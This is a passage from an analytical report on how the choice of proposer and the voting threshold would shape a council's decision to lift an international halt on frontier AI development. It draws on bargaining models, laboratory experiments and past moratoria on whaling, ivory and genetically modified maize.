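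| Security-first states | B | B |
| States without frontier developers | C | C |
| None: prefers the halt to every package | Halt | Halt |

Raising the threshold changes the result for only one of the four proposers, but the choice of proposer matters at every threshold. Even when all fifteen states must agree, the proposer can choose between B and C.

The results differ because the most reluctant states dislike the halt more in the second example. In the first, state 1 is almost content with the halt, so under unanimity the proposer can pass only caps up to 0.4. In the second, even the security-first states prefer both B and C to the halt, so a unanimity rule removes neither.

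The number of terms in the package isn't the cause. Suppose every state in the first example wanted a cap one power of ten higher, so their ideal caps ran from 1.2 to 4.0. State 1 would then accept any cap up to 2.4. Under unanimity, the permissive secretariat would get 2.4 and the cautious one 0.6, a difference of 1.8. Conversely, if the security-first states preferred the halt to C, only B could pass at eleven votes or more, and the first three proposers would all choose it.

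The fourth proposer is a gatekeeper, who can keep the halt in place under any threshold by proposing nothing. In the first example, with a threshold of eight votes, replacing the permissive secretariat with a gatekeeper would lower the cap by the full 3.0, more than any change of threshold in the table would.

### How closely the outcome follows a player's wishes

The answers so far depend on which proposers we compare. *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) offers a way to average over many possible proposers. It defines a player's power as how far the outcome moves when that player's ideal outcome moves slightly, divided by the size of that slight move. A score of 1 means the outcome moves as far as the player's ideal does, and a score of 0 means the outcome doesn't move.

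Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed an index of power based on how close outcomes usually come to a player's ideal. Napel and Widgrén object that a player can score well through luck, without influencing anything. For example, the 1957 Treaty of Rome gave Luxembourg too few votes ever to be decisive, but Luxembourg often got what it wanted because it agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands.

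Their measure is easy to apply to a single offer. In their example, five voters and a proposer have ideals somewhere between 0 and 1, the status quo is 0, and the proposal needs four votes. The second most cautious voter is therefore the pivotal one, whose vote the proposer needs. There are two cases:

- If the proposer's ideal is less than twice the pivotal voter's, the proposer gets it. The proposer's power is 1 and every voter's is 0.
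- If it is more, the outcome is twice the pivotal voter's ideal. The proposer's power is 0 and the pivotal voter's is 2, because each small change in that voter's ideal moves the outcome twice as far.

Napel and Widgrén then suppose that all the ideals are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the proposer's power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15, so the proposer has more than four times as much influence as any one voter. The five voters together have 0.75, slightly more than the proposer.

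The same calculation for a council of fifteen shows how these scores change with the threshold.

| Votes required out of 15 | Proposer's power | Each state's power | All fifteen states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.75 |

Under a simple majority rule, the outcome follows the proposer's wishes almost completely. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires ten votes, the proposer still has more influence than all fifteen states together. If eleven or more votes are required, the states together have more. Under unanimity, the proposer has about as much influence as a single state. On these assumptions, the choice of proposer matters a great deal at the thresholds treaties commonly use. A threshold high enough to change this would let four or five states keep the halt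 in place.

The assumptions could understate or overstate the proposer's influence. If governments chose a proposer whose views were close to their own, the proposer would rarely run into the limit, so the outcome would follow the proposer's wishes even more closely. But if many states were nearly content with the halt, the limit would be low and the proposer would run into it often. The measure covers only small changes in what a proposer wants, so it leaves out the effect of replacing a willing proposer with a gatekeeper.

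### Proposers and voters in the European Union

The European Commission makes the first proposal under several European Union procedures, which differ in how easily others can change it. Under co-decision, the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote, can both amend the Commission's text. If they still disagree, they negotiate in a Conciliation Committee. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, argue that the Commission's right to write the first draft has no effect on the content of the law, because everyone can foresee the result of those final negotiations and nobody accepts anything worse earlier.

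The voting threshold inside each body has a large effect on that body's influence over the outcome. Napel and Widgrén assume that members of the Parliament and the Council have similar views, but the Parliament decides by simple majority and the Council needs a qualified majority. A small shift in the Council's collective position moves the outcome about 54 percent as far on average, compared with only about 4 percent for a small shift in the Parliament's position.

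We can see why by supposing that a halt treaty required two bodies to agree on a new cap. States in both bodies want caps spread evenly from 0.2 to 3.0 powers of ten above the halt. One body is a council of fifteen that needs eleven votes, so its pivotal state wants 1.0. The other is a larger conference that decides by simple majority, and its median member wants 1.6. A cap of 1.0 brings each body 1.0 closer to what it wants. With a higher cap, the conference would gain exactly as much as the council lost, so Nash's bargaining solution favours equal gains in this case and selects 1.0. The cap would stay at 1.0 if the conference's median member came to want 1.8, but it would rise to 1.2 if the council's pivotal state came to want 1.2.

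A high threshold makes it harder for the council to act, but it also gives the council more influence over the conference. A drafter could therefore strengthen one of two bodies by raising the number of votes it needs to act, without giving it any new right to propose.

The 54-to-4 ratio is probably too extreme. The more cautious body gets its exact ideal only if there is one dimension and each body's satisfaction falls steadily with distance from its own ideal. Napel and Widgrén find that with more dimensions or other preferences, the outcome still tends to be closer to the more cautious body's ideal but need not match it. Slapin estimates from actual European decisions that the Parliament has a third of the governments' collective influence, far more than the model implies.

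*Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* (Napel and Widgrén, 2011) analyses the EU's consultation procedure, which gives the Commission an advantage. The Council could accept the Commission's text by a qualified majority, which under the rules of the time required at least 255 of 345 weighted votes and two lesser conditions, but it could amend the text only unanimously. Whenever the Commission could get its ideal policy accepted, the pivotal government's preferences did not affect the outcome.

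Suppose the council in the first example needed ten votes to accept a cap and fifteen to amend it. The permissive secretariat's offer of 2.4 would be safe from amendment, because state 1 would want to lower it and state 15 would want to raise it. But the right to amend would still help the voters a little. If they would otherwise reject the offer, all fifteen could agree on an increase of between 0.2 and 0.4 instead. This would restrain the secretariat in the same way as an automatic increase, forcing it to lower its offer to between 2.0 and 2.2.

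European law also gives the Council a partial defence against gatekeeping by letting it ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission could respond with a text that changed nothing, but the governments could then amend it if they all agreed. A similar clause in a halt treaty would let the invented council adopt B or C over a gatekeeper's objections, though any single state could block the amendment.

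### What the right to propose earns in experiments

In all these calculations, proposers take as much as the voters will let them. The students in Frechette and colleagues' experiment took less, but other experiments suggest that the threshold still greatly affects how much proposers take. Most of these experiments also use Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule for dividing a sum of money. Every proposer wants more money, so the proposer's share measures what the right to propose is worth.

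Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, changed only the number of votes required. In groups of three, 48 Oxford students divided £20 over 15 periods, with new groups each time. Half of the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. The sum shrank by 10 percent whenever a proposal failed. In theory, an offer of 30 or 31 percent is then enough to win a vote, so a proposer should keep about 70 percent when one other vote is needed and about 40 percent when two are.

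| | Two of three votes required | All three votes required |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share, predicted | 69–70% | 38–40% |
| Proposer's share, observed | About 60% when one member got nothing | 31–40% in nearly all proposals |
| First-round proposals that pass, predicted | 100% | 100% |
| First-round proposals that passed, observed | 87% | 70% |
| Offers at the predicted price of a vote that members rejected | 48% | 64% |

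The higher threshold reduced the proposer's share roughly as the theory predicts. Under majority rule, students needed practice to use the proposer's advantage. About half of the proposals in the first period were equal splits, but in the last ten periods more than three quarters gave one member nothing. The average proposer's demand rose by more than 15 percentage points between the first period and the last. It did not change similarly under unanimity.

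Unanimity also caused more delay, partly because three people had to agree instead of two and partly because individual members were more likely to reject the same low offer when they had a veto. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a member who refuses an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing next time, while under unanimity every later proposal must include that member. But holding out gained members little. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could follow, members who had rejected an average of 28 percent later received offers averaging 32 percent, which were worth about 29 percent of the original sum because it had shrunk by a tenth.

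Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity again caused more delay, though the difference was no greater in the larger groups. A council of fifteen may therefore see more failed offers, each of which would prolong the halt. The tables of outcomes leave out this delay because they assume that a proposer always knows which offer will pass.

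A veto for one member has a very different effect from a veto for everybody. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) predicts that when only one member has a veto, the others get nothing. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested this with committees of three. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) describes two versions, in which the sum being divided shrank by either 50 or 5 percent after a failed proposal. Kagel and colleagues found that the veto substantially increased the proposer's power and that committees with a veto player took longer to agree. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one.

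According to Miller and Vanberg's account of the experiment, the veto players got larger shares than other members whether or not they were proposing. But they did not take everything they could have under the theory. If a halt treaty gave vetoes to a few powerful states and also let those states propose, they would have both advantages.

These experiments are small, but many others have measured the proposer's share under simple majority. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled the comparable ones published through 2018. The table gives average shares in first-round proposals in games six to ten, when participants had some experience. In some experiments, participants could send each other written messages before making proposals.

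| Group size | Lost after each failed round | Predicted share | Observed without messages | Observed with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 83% | 50% | Not tested |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 56% | Not tested |
| 3 | 10% | 70% | 54% | Not tested |
| 3 | 5% | 68% | 49% | Not tested |
| 3 | Nothing | 67% | 52% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | Nothing | 60% | 40% | Not tested |
| 7 | 50% | 78% | 26% | Not tested |

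Proposers always took more than an equal share, but without messages they took much less than predicted. The theory also predicts that they take more when delay greatly reduces the payoffs, but Baranski and Morton found no significant effect. They therefore conclude in their working paper that the theory predicts the proposer's share badly. In the published version, Baranski and Morton (2021) emphasise that the outcomes are qualitatively in line with the theory. Both descriptions are fair, since the theory correctly predicts that proposers gain, but not by how much.

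The experiments that allowed messages are probably a better guide to a council of governments, which would talk constantly before a vote. Messages brought the proposer's share much closer to the prediction, and Baranski and Morton note that participants in one experiment used them to ask proposers to leave others out. Groups that could communicate were also about 9 percentage points less likely to reject the first proposal. A Director-General who could consult governments privately might therefore gain more from the right to propose than the students who had to guess what others would accept.

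When a proposal failed and bargaining continued, members who had disliked their share also retaliated against the proposer and, to some extent, against those who had voted for the proposal. Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers who expect retaliation may ask for less. In the experiments, participants could hold a grudge only until their group reached an agreement, because they could not identify each other in the next game. Governments on a halt council, by contrast, would know who had made the last offer and who had voted for it.

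## What votes on ending earlier moratoria show

Governments have bargained over packages for easing bans on commercial whaling, the ivory trade and, in the European Union, new genetically modified crops. Each time, some states wanted to resume an activity that others thought dangerous or wrong, and they argued about quantities, inspection and dates.

### Three quarters to reopen whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) keeps its catch limits in a document called the Schedule. Each member government has one vote, and Article III of the founding treaty requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions but three quarters of the members voting for a change to the Schedule (International Whaling Commission, *The Convention*). In 1982, the members used this procedure to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. Paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule also committed them to assess whale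 stocks and consider other limits by 1990. It contained no rule for what would happen if they couldn't agree, so the limits stayed at zero, and any group of members with slightly more than a quarter of the votes can keep them there.

The whaling ban has never bound every member, because a member that files an objection to a Schedule change is exempt from it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept hunting under permits for scientific research. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection of its own. The alternative to a resumption package was therefore a status quo in which three governments already hunted whales on terms they set themselves.

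In 1994, members of the International Whaling Commission endorsed a formula for setting annual catch limits on healthy whale stocks. They would not use it until they had also agreed on inspection and observers, and by 2007 those talks had reached an impasse. Governments that opposed all commercial whaling had little reason to hurry.

### The package of 2010

In 2009, the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) gave themselves a year to find a compromise. A support group of twelve countries, including Australia, Iceland, Japan and the United States, tried to write one and failed. It then asked the IWC's chair and vice-chair to produce a text. They circulated the *Proposed Consensus Decision to Improve the Conservation of Whales* in April 2010, partly because members must have 60 days' notice of any change to the Schedule.

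The package had a cap, conditions and dates:

- Whalers could take up to 400 Antarctic minke whales a season for five seasons, then 200 for five more. Scientific advice could lower any limit but never raise it above the original figure.
- Whaling ships would carry satellite trackers and accept international observers. A DNA register would allow inspectors to trace meat on sale to a particular whale. Only countries that had authorised whaling in 2009 could use the new limits.
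- The arrangement would run until 2020, with a review in 2015, and then expire.

Under the package, the moratorium would formally remain, but members would suspend all whaling under objections and research permits. They would also promise not to object to the package. The need for this promise made the three-quarters rule nearly irrelevant. If all 69 members present on the first day of the June meeting had voted, 52 could have adopted the package, but Japan could then have objected and continued whaling as before. The chair and vice-chair recommended the text only if everyone could accept it.

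They warned that it did not necessarily represent even their own views, and that everybody would dislike its example catch limits for one reason or another. Australia's environment minister, Peter Garrett, complained that it would let Iceland, Japan and Norway hunt almost 13,000 whales in ten years, according to a release in Pick-upau's *Environmental Panorama* (2010). Iceland was worried about a clause, still in brackets, that limited whale products to domestic use. Megafishnet's *Proposed Consensus Decision from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which relays an account from Iceland's fisheries ministry, describes the clause as effectively a ban on international trade.

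When the International Whaling Commission met in Agadir, Morocco, it suspended the public session for two days while ten groups of countries held almost 30 closed negotiating sessions. The commission's *Chair's Summary Report for the 62nd Annual and Associated Meetings* (2010) lists the issues that still divided members afterwards: the moratorium, the number of whales, research permits, indigenous whaling, sanctuaries and trade. The members never voted on the proposed package, and they agreed to pause the talks for a year. Japan blamed the failure to reach a deal on a demand that it end its Antarctic hunt by a fixed date. It had already agreed to cut its quota there from 935 whales to 200, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

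This package would probably have failed even if someone else had written it. The chair and vice-chair had months of private discussions to draw on and no obvious stake in the result, which is about as favourable a position as a chair can have under Tallberg's theory. A lower voting threshold would not have helped either, because members had the right to object.

The status quo was a bigger obstacle, because neither side had much to lose if the package failed. Whaling countries could keep hunting, and their opponents could keep the ban on paper. The two sides also measured the package against different baselines. The chair and vice-chair said its limits were well below current catches, so it looked like a reduction to anyone who compared it with those catches. It looked like an increase of 13,000 whales to a government that compared it with the official limit of zero.

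### Japan's package of 2018

Eight years later, Japan wrote its own package, *Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018). Its amendment to the Schedule would have required catch limits for stocks that the IWC's scientists had found abundant. Its resolution would have created a Sustainable Whaling Committee and recommended a diplomatic conference to change the treaty's voting rule.

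Summaries of Japan's proposal often made its voting rule sound broader than it was. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan at the International Whaling Commission*, for example, describes a move to a simple majority for amendments to the Schedule. The proposal applied the simple majority only to amendments that a relevant committee had recommended by consensus.

Whaling countries could easily have met this condition, because their new committee would contain only governments "committed to promoting sustainable whaling". Supporters of whale sanctuaries could have used the existing Conservation Committee in the same way, but any whaling country on that committee could have withheld its consent. Japan was therefore asking both for a lower voting threshold and for proposals to come from a committee that favored whaling.

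The two parts of the package initially needed different majorities. In a joint statement for the meeting, Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF objected that a resolution, which needs only a simple majority, could not commit the IWC to a later change in the Schedule, and that members therefore could not vote on it. On the last day, Japan added a sentence under which the resolution would take effect only if the Schedule amendment passed. The whole package then needed a three-quarters majority (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018*, 2018).

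It lost by 27 votes to 41. The members held three other important votes that week, and together they show how much the threshold mattered.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, without abstentions | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limits for indigenous subsistence hunts | 58 | 7 | 5 | 89% | 75% |
| Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | 75% |
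| Declaration reaffirming the moratorium | 40 | 27 | 4 | 60% | More than 50% |
| Japan's package | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | 75% |

Japan's package would have failed under a simple majority too. It needed three votes in favor for each vote against, so with 41 members opposed it needed 123 supporters, and the IWC had only 89 members. Sixteen of those members could not vote because they had not paid their contributions. If all sixteen had paid and supported Japan, the result would have been 43 to 41, still far short of three to one.

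India suggested a two-thirds rule as a compromise, but it would not have changed any of the four results. A simple majority would have changed one, creating the sanctuary that Japan opposed. Japan argued that an easier voting rule would help both camps. On that week's votes, it would have helped the camp opposing Japan first, provided that the Conservation Committee could agree to recommend the sanctuary.

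The vote on subsistence hunting suggests that drafting matters, and that someone else might have written a package that passed. The four countries with such hunts wanted their catch limits to renew automatically, and several Latin American governments objected. The four consulted overnight and returned with a text that had stronger safeguards and gave the IWC more powers of review, and 58 members voted for it. Japan, by contrast, had circulated its proposal three months before the meeting and asked everyone to accept it as a package. Australia called this an unwillingness to engage in dialogue, while Japan complained that nobody had made a counter-proposal.

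But the declaration in the table is stronger evidence that drafting was not Japan's main problem. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium, and it passed by 40 to 27 the day before the vote on Japan's proposal. The count on the proposal was almost exactly the reverse, so most governments seem to have been voting for or against commercial whaling itself. A tactful author could have won over only governments that objected to Japan's terms rather than to whaling, and there may have been very few of them.

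The subsistence countries also won a better fallback for future votes. Their old limits expired every few years and took a three-quarters vote to renew, so a minority could stop a hunt by refusing. Under the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, limits renew every six years from 2026 if three conditions hold. The scientists must advise that the hunt will not harm the stock, the country must not ask for a change based on need, and the Commission must find that the country has supplied the required information on time and is continuing the hunt as before. To stop a hunt, an opponent now has to argue that one of these conditions has not been met.

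### Ivory and a pause on new proposals

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) controls trade through lists of species. Some entries carry notes with special terms for particular countries, and the notes for southern Africa's elephants determine whether governments may sell ivory. Article XV requires two thirds of the parties present and voting to change a listing. Abstentions don't count, so just over a third of the votes cast can block a sale or a stricter ban.

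The treaty also requires governments to submit proposals at least 150 days before a conference. At the conference, the rules of procedure allow parties to amend a proposal only to reduce its scope or make it more precise. For example, they can lower a request to sell 40 tons of ivory to 20 tons, but they can't raise it to 60. This protects governments that decided how to vote, or whether to attend, based on the original text.

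Countries brought two rival plans to the conference in The Hague in June 2007. Botswana wanted to sell 40 tonnes of ivory from its stocks and then export up to eight tonnes a year. Kenya and Mali, which feared that any sale would encourage poaching, wanted a 20-year ban on ivory from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The African countries with elephants met separately throughout the conference and reached an agreement with the help of their ministers, according to a press release reposted by Pick-upau (2007), a Brazilian environmental group.

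Chad and Zambia presented the result on behalf of the African countries. It combined four terms, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 June 2007* (2007) sets out:

- The four southern countries could each make one sale of government ivory registered by 31 January 2007, on top of the sales that the parties had approved in 2002.
- The CITES authorities would first verify the buyers.
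- CITES's Standing Committee could stop the trade if a country broke the rules or if sales harmed elephants elsewhere.
- Nobody would submit further proposals for ivory trade until nine years after the sale.

The parties accepted the plan by consensus, according to Species Survival Network's *XIV Conference of the Parties* (2007). *CITES* (2007), a statement by the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC, called the agreement the end of an 18-year impasse.

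As part of the deal that allowed their sale, the southern countries gave up the right to propose more sales for a time. CITES conferences take place every two or three years, and Kenya might otherwise have had to defeat a new request at each one. Without the compromise, it would also have had to accept the sale of 60 tons that the parties had approved in 2002 and that had received its final go-ahead earlier that month. A pause on proposals was therefore useful to Kenya, whereas a promise of good behaviour from the southern countries might have been worth very little. States on an AI council could make a similar trade, in which cautious governments accept one increase in the cap and permissive governments agree not to ask for another for several years.

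The wording of such a pause affects who can still make proposals. The Bulletin's account seems to describe a pause on proposals from any country, but Species Survival Network and African Wildlife Foundation's *African Governments Reach Consensus on Ivory Sales* both describe a pause on proposals from the four southern countries. On that reading, any other country with a stock of ivory could have asked at the next conference for permission to sell it.

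The narrowing rule favours whoever opens with the larger request. Negotiators could reach the compromise from Botswana's proposal by removing the annual exports and adding a pause. They could not have reached it from Kenya and Mali's proposal alone, because they could narrow that proposal by shortening the ban but not by adding a sale. The compromise did not fit perfectly within Botswana's proposal either, since Botswana had asked to sell 40 tonnes and the compromise let it sell everything it had registered in time. A party that opposed the deal might have challenged it on this ground, but none did, since all of them accepted it.

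Neither original plan went to a vote, so we can't know whether either had two-thirds support. If both sides doubted they had enough votes, the threshold would have given each a reason to compromise. Under a simple majority rule, the larger side might have been tempted to force a vote. Who proposed the compromise probably mattered too. Countries that had spent years on opposite sides proposed it jointly, which gave everyone else an easy reason to agree. The same terms from Botswana alone might have looked like an opening bid.

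### Maize that most governments did not support

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops and foods in 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999, France and Greece called for a halt to approvals, and Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg backed them. Belgium and Austria joined later, which gave the group enough votes to block any new approval in the Council of Ministers, according to a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004).

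The product that ended the moratorium was Bt11, a sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta that resists insects. Under the procedure then in force, approval could take three steps:

1. The European Commission drafted a decision and submitted it to a committee of officials from the member states. The committee could approve it by a qualified majority, which at the time meant 62 of 87 weighted votes.
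2. If the committee did not approve it, the Commission sent a proposal to the Council, where ministers had three months to approve or reject it, again by qualified majority. They could amend it only unanimously.
3. If the ministers did neither, the Commission adopted its own proposal.

The committee voted on 8 December 2003. Times Higher Education reports that the draft received 33 votes, barely half of what it needed. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 30 January 2004. On 7 April, the governments' ambassadors found no qualified majority for or against it, according to a Council document reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Report on the Proposed Council Decision Authorising the Placing on the Market* (2004). Ministers met on 26 April and found that positions had not changed enough for a decision, according to the minutes in Times Higher Education's *Genetically Modified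 Maize Bt 11* (2004). On 19 May, the Commission itself approved the maize.

Bt11 maize won 38 percent of the votes in the EU committee, and Japan's whaling package won 39 percent at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), with abstentions counted in both totals. Bt11 was approved and the whaling package failed because the EU and the IWC had different defaults when members did not agree. The whaling ban stayed in place, while the European Commission's text became law unless opponents gathered 62 votes against it.

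The high voting threshold protected the proposal to end the moratorium, whereas such thresholds normally protect the moratorium itself. If approval had required a simple majority of the weighted votes, and the moratorium had stayed in place without one, Bt11 would have fallen 11 votes short. If a simple majority had been enough to reject the proposal, the result would have depended on the governments that abstained. According to a press report reposted in GMWatch's *Health fears over GM corn as Britain backs US imports* before the final decision, six governments were expected to support the licence, six to oppose it and three to abstain.

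The same report accused some governments of hiding behind rules that let the maize through without their formal support. A minister who wanted the maize approved but feared how voters would react could abstain and blame the Commission. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow something similar if a higher cap took effect unless the United States or China vetoed it. Either government could then stop the change alone, whereas six governments could not stop the approval in Europe.

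Ending the moratorium also required a Commission willing to propose approvals. Only the Commission could start the procedure, and it made the final decision when the governments were divided. Governments with a blocking minority could keep the Council from approving a crop, but they could not stop the Commission from approving it afterwards. The moratorium could therefore last only as long as the Commission did not carry a proposal through to approval. A Commission that shared France's doubts could have prolonged it by not proposing Bt11.

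The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) covered only one company's maize. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reports that the approval was valid for ten years and allowed people to eat the maize, fresh or tinned, but not to grow it. Later products needed their own decisions, and the governments often divided in the same way. *Europe Still Resisting GMOs*, from the Oakland Institute, a group critical of the approvals, lists repeated failures to reach a qualified majority after December 2003. The rule for breaking a deadlock therefore shaped a series of decisions.

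### Comparing the cases

| | Whaling, 2010 | Whaling, 2018 | Ivory, 2007 | Maize, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the final text | Chair and vice-chair | Japan | African countries with elephants | European Commission |
| Who could change it | Members, in negotiations | Japan revised its own text; India's suggestion did not enter it | Any party, but only to narrow a proposal | Member states, if unanimous |
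| Votes required | Three quarters, but the chairs sought consensus | Three quarters | Two thirds | Qualified majority to approve or reject |
| If members did not agree | Ban and existing hunts continued | Ban and existing hunts continued | Only the earlier 60-ton sale went ahead | Commission adopted its proposal |
| Result | No vote | Lost, 27 to 41 | Adopted by consensus | Approved without a qualified majority |
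| Would a lower threshold have changed it? | Probably not, because whaling countries could object | No, even at a simple majority | Unknown, but it might have discouraged compromise | Not for approval; possibly for rejection |
| Would a different proposer have changed it? | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, if only one side had proposed it | Yes, if unwilling to propose |

Four episodes in three organisations are too few to show how often either rule matters. They were also chosen because their proposals, like a resumption package, had limits, conditions and dates. A random sample of bans might look quite different, since it would include bans that nobody tried to lift, sometimes because a gatekeeper kept the question from coming up. Two of the four packages passed, but that can't be used to estimate the odds that an AI council would pass one.

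None of these organisations changed one rule while everything else stayed the same. The whaling packages of 2010 and 2018 come closest to testing whether the proposer matters, since the threshold was the same and the author changed from two neutral officials to a whaling government. But the terms also differed, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice had ruled against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic. In Europe, the Commission approved Bt11 under new labelling requirements, which it emphasised in its announcement (*Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions*, Times Higher Education, 2004). Those requirements may have made approval easier to defend than it would have been in 1999.

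The votes on the South Atlantic sanctuary show how much a margin can change under the same voting rule. In 2018 the proposal fell nine votes short of the required three quarters. Japan, which had opposed it, left the IWC the following year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) confirms that the three-quarters rule still applied at the 2024 meeting. The sanctuary failed there by one vote, according to a campaign group's release in Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024).
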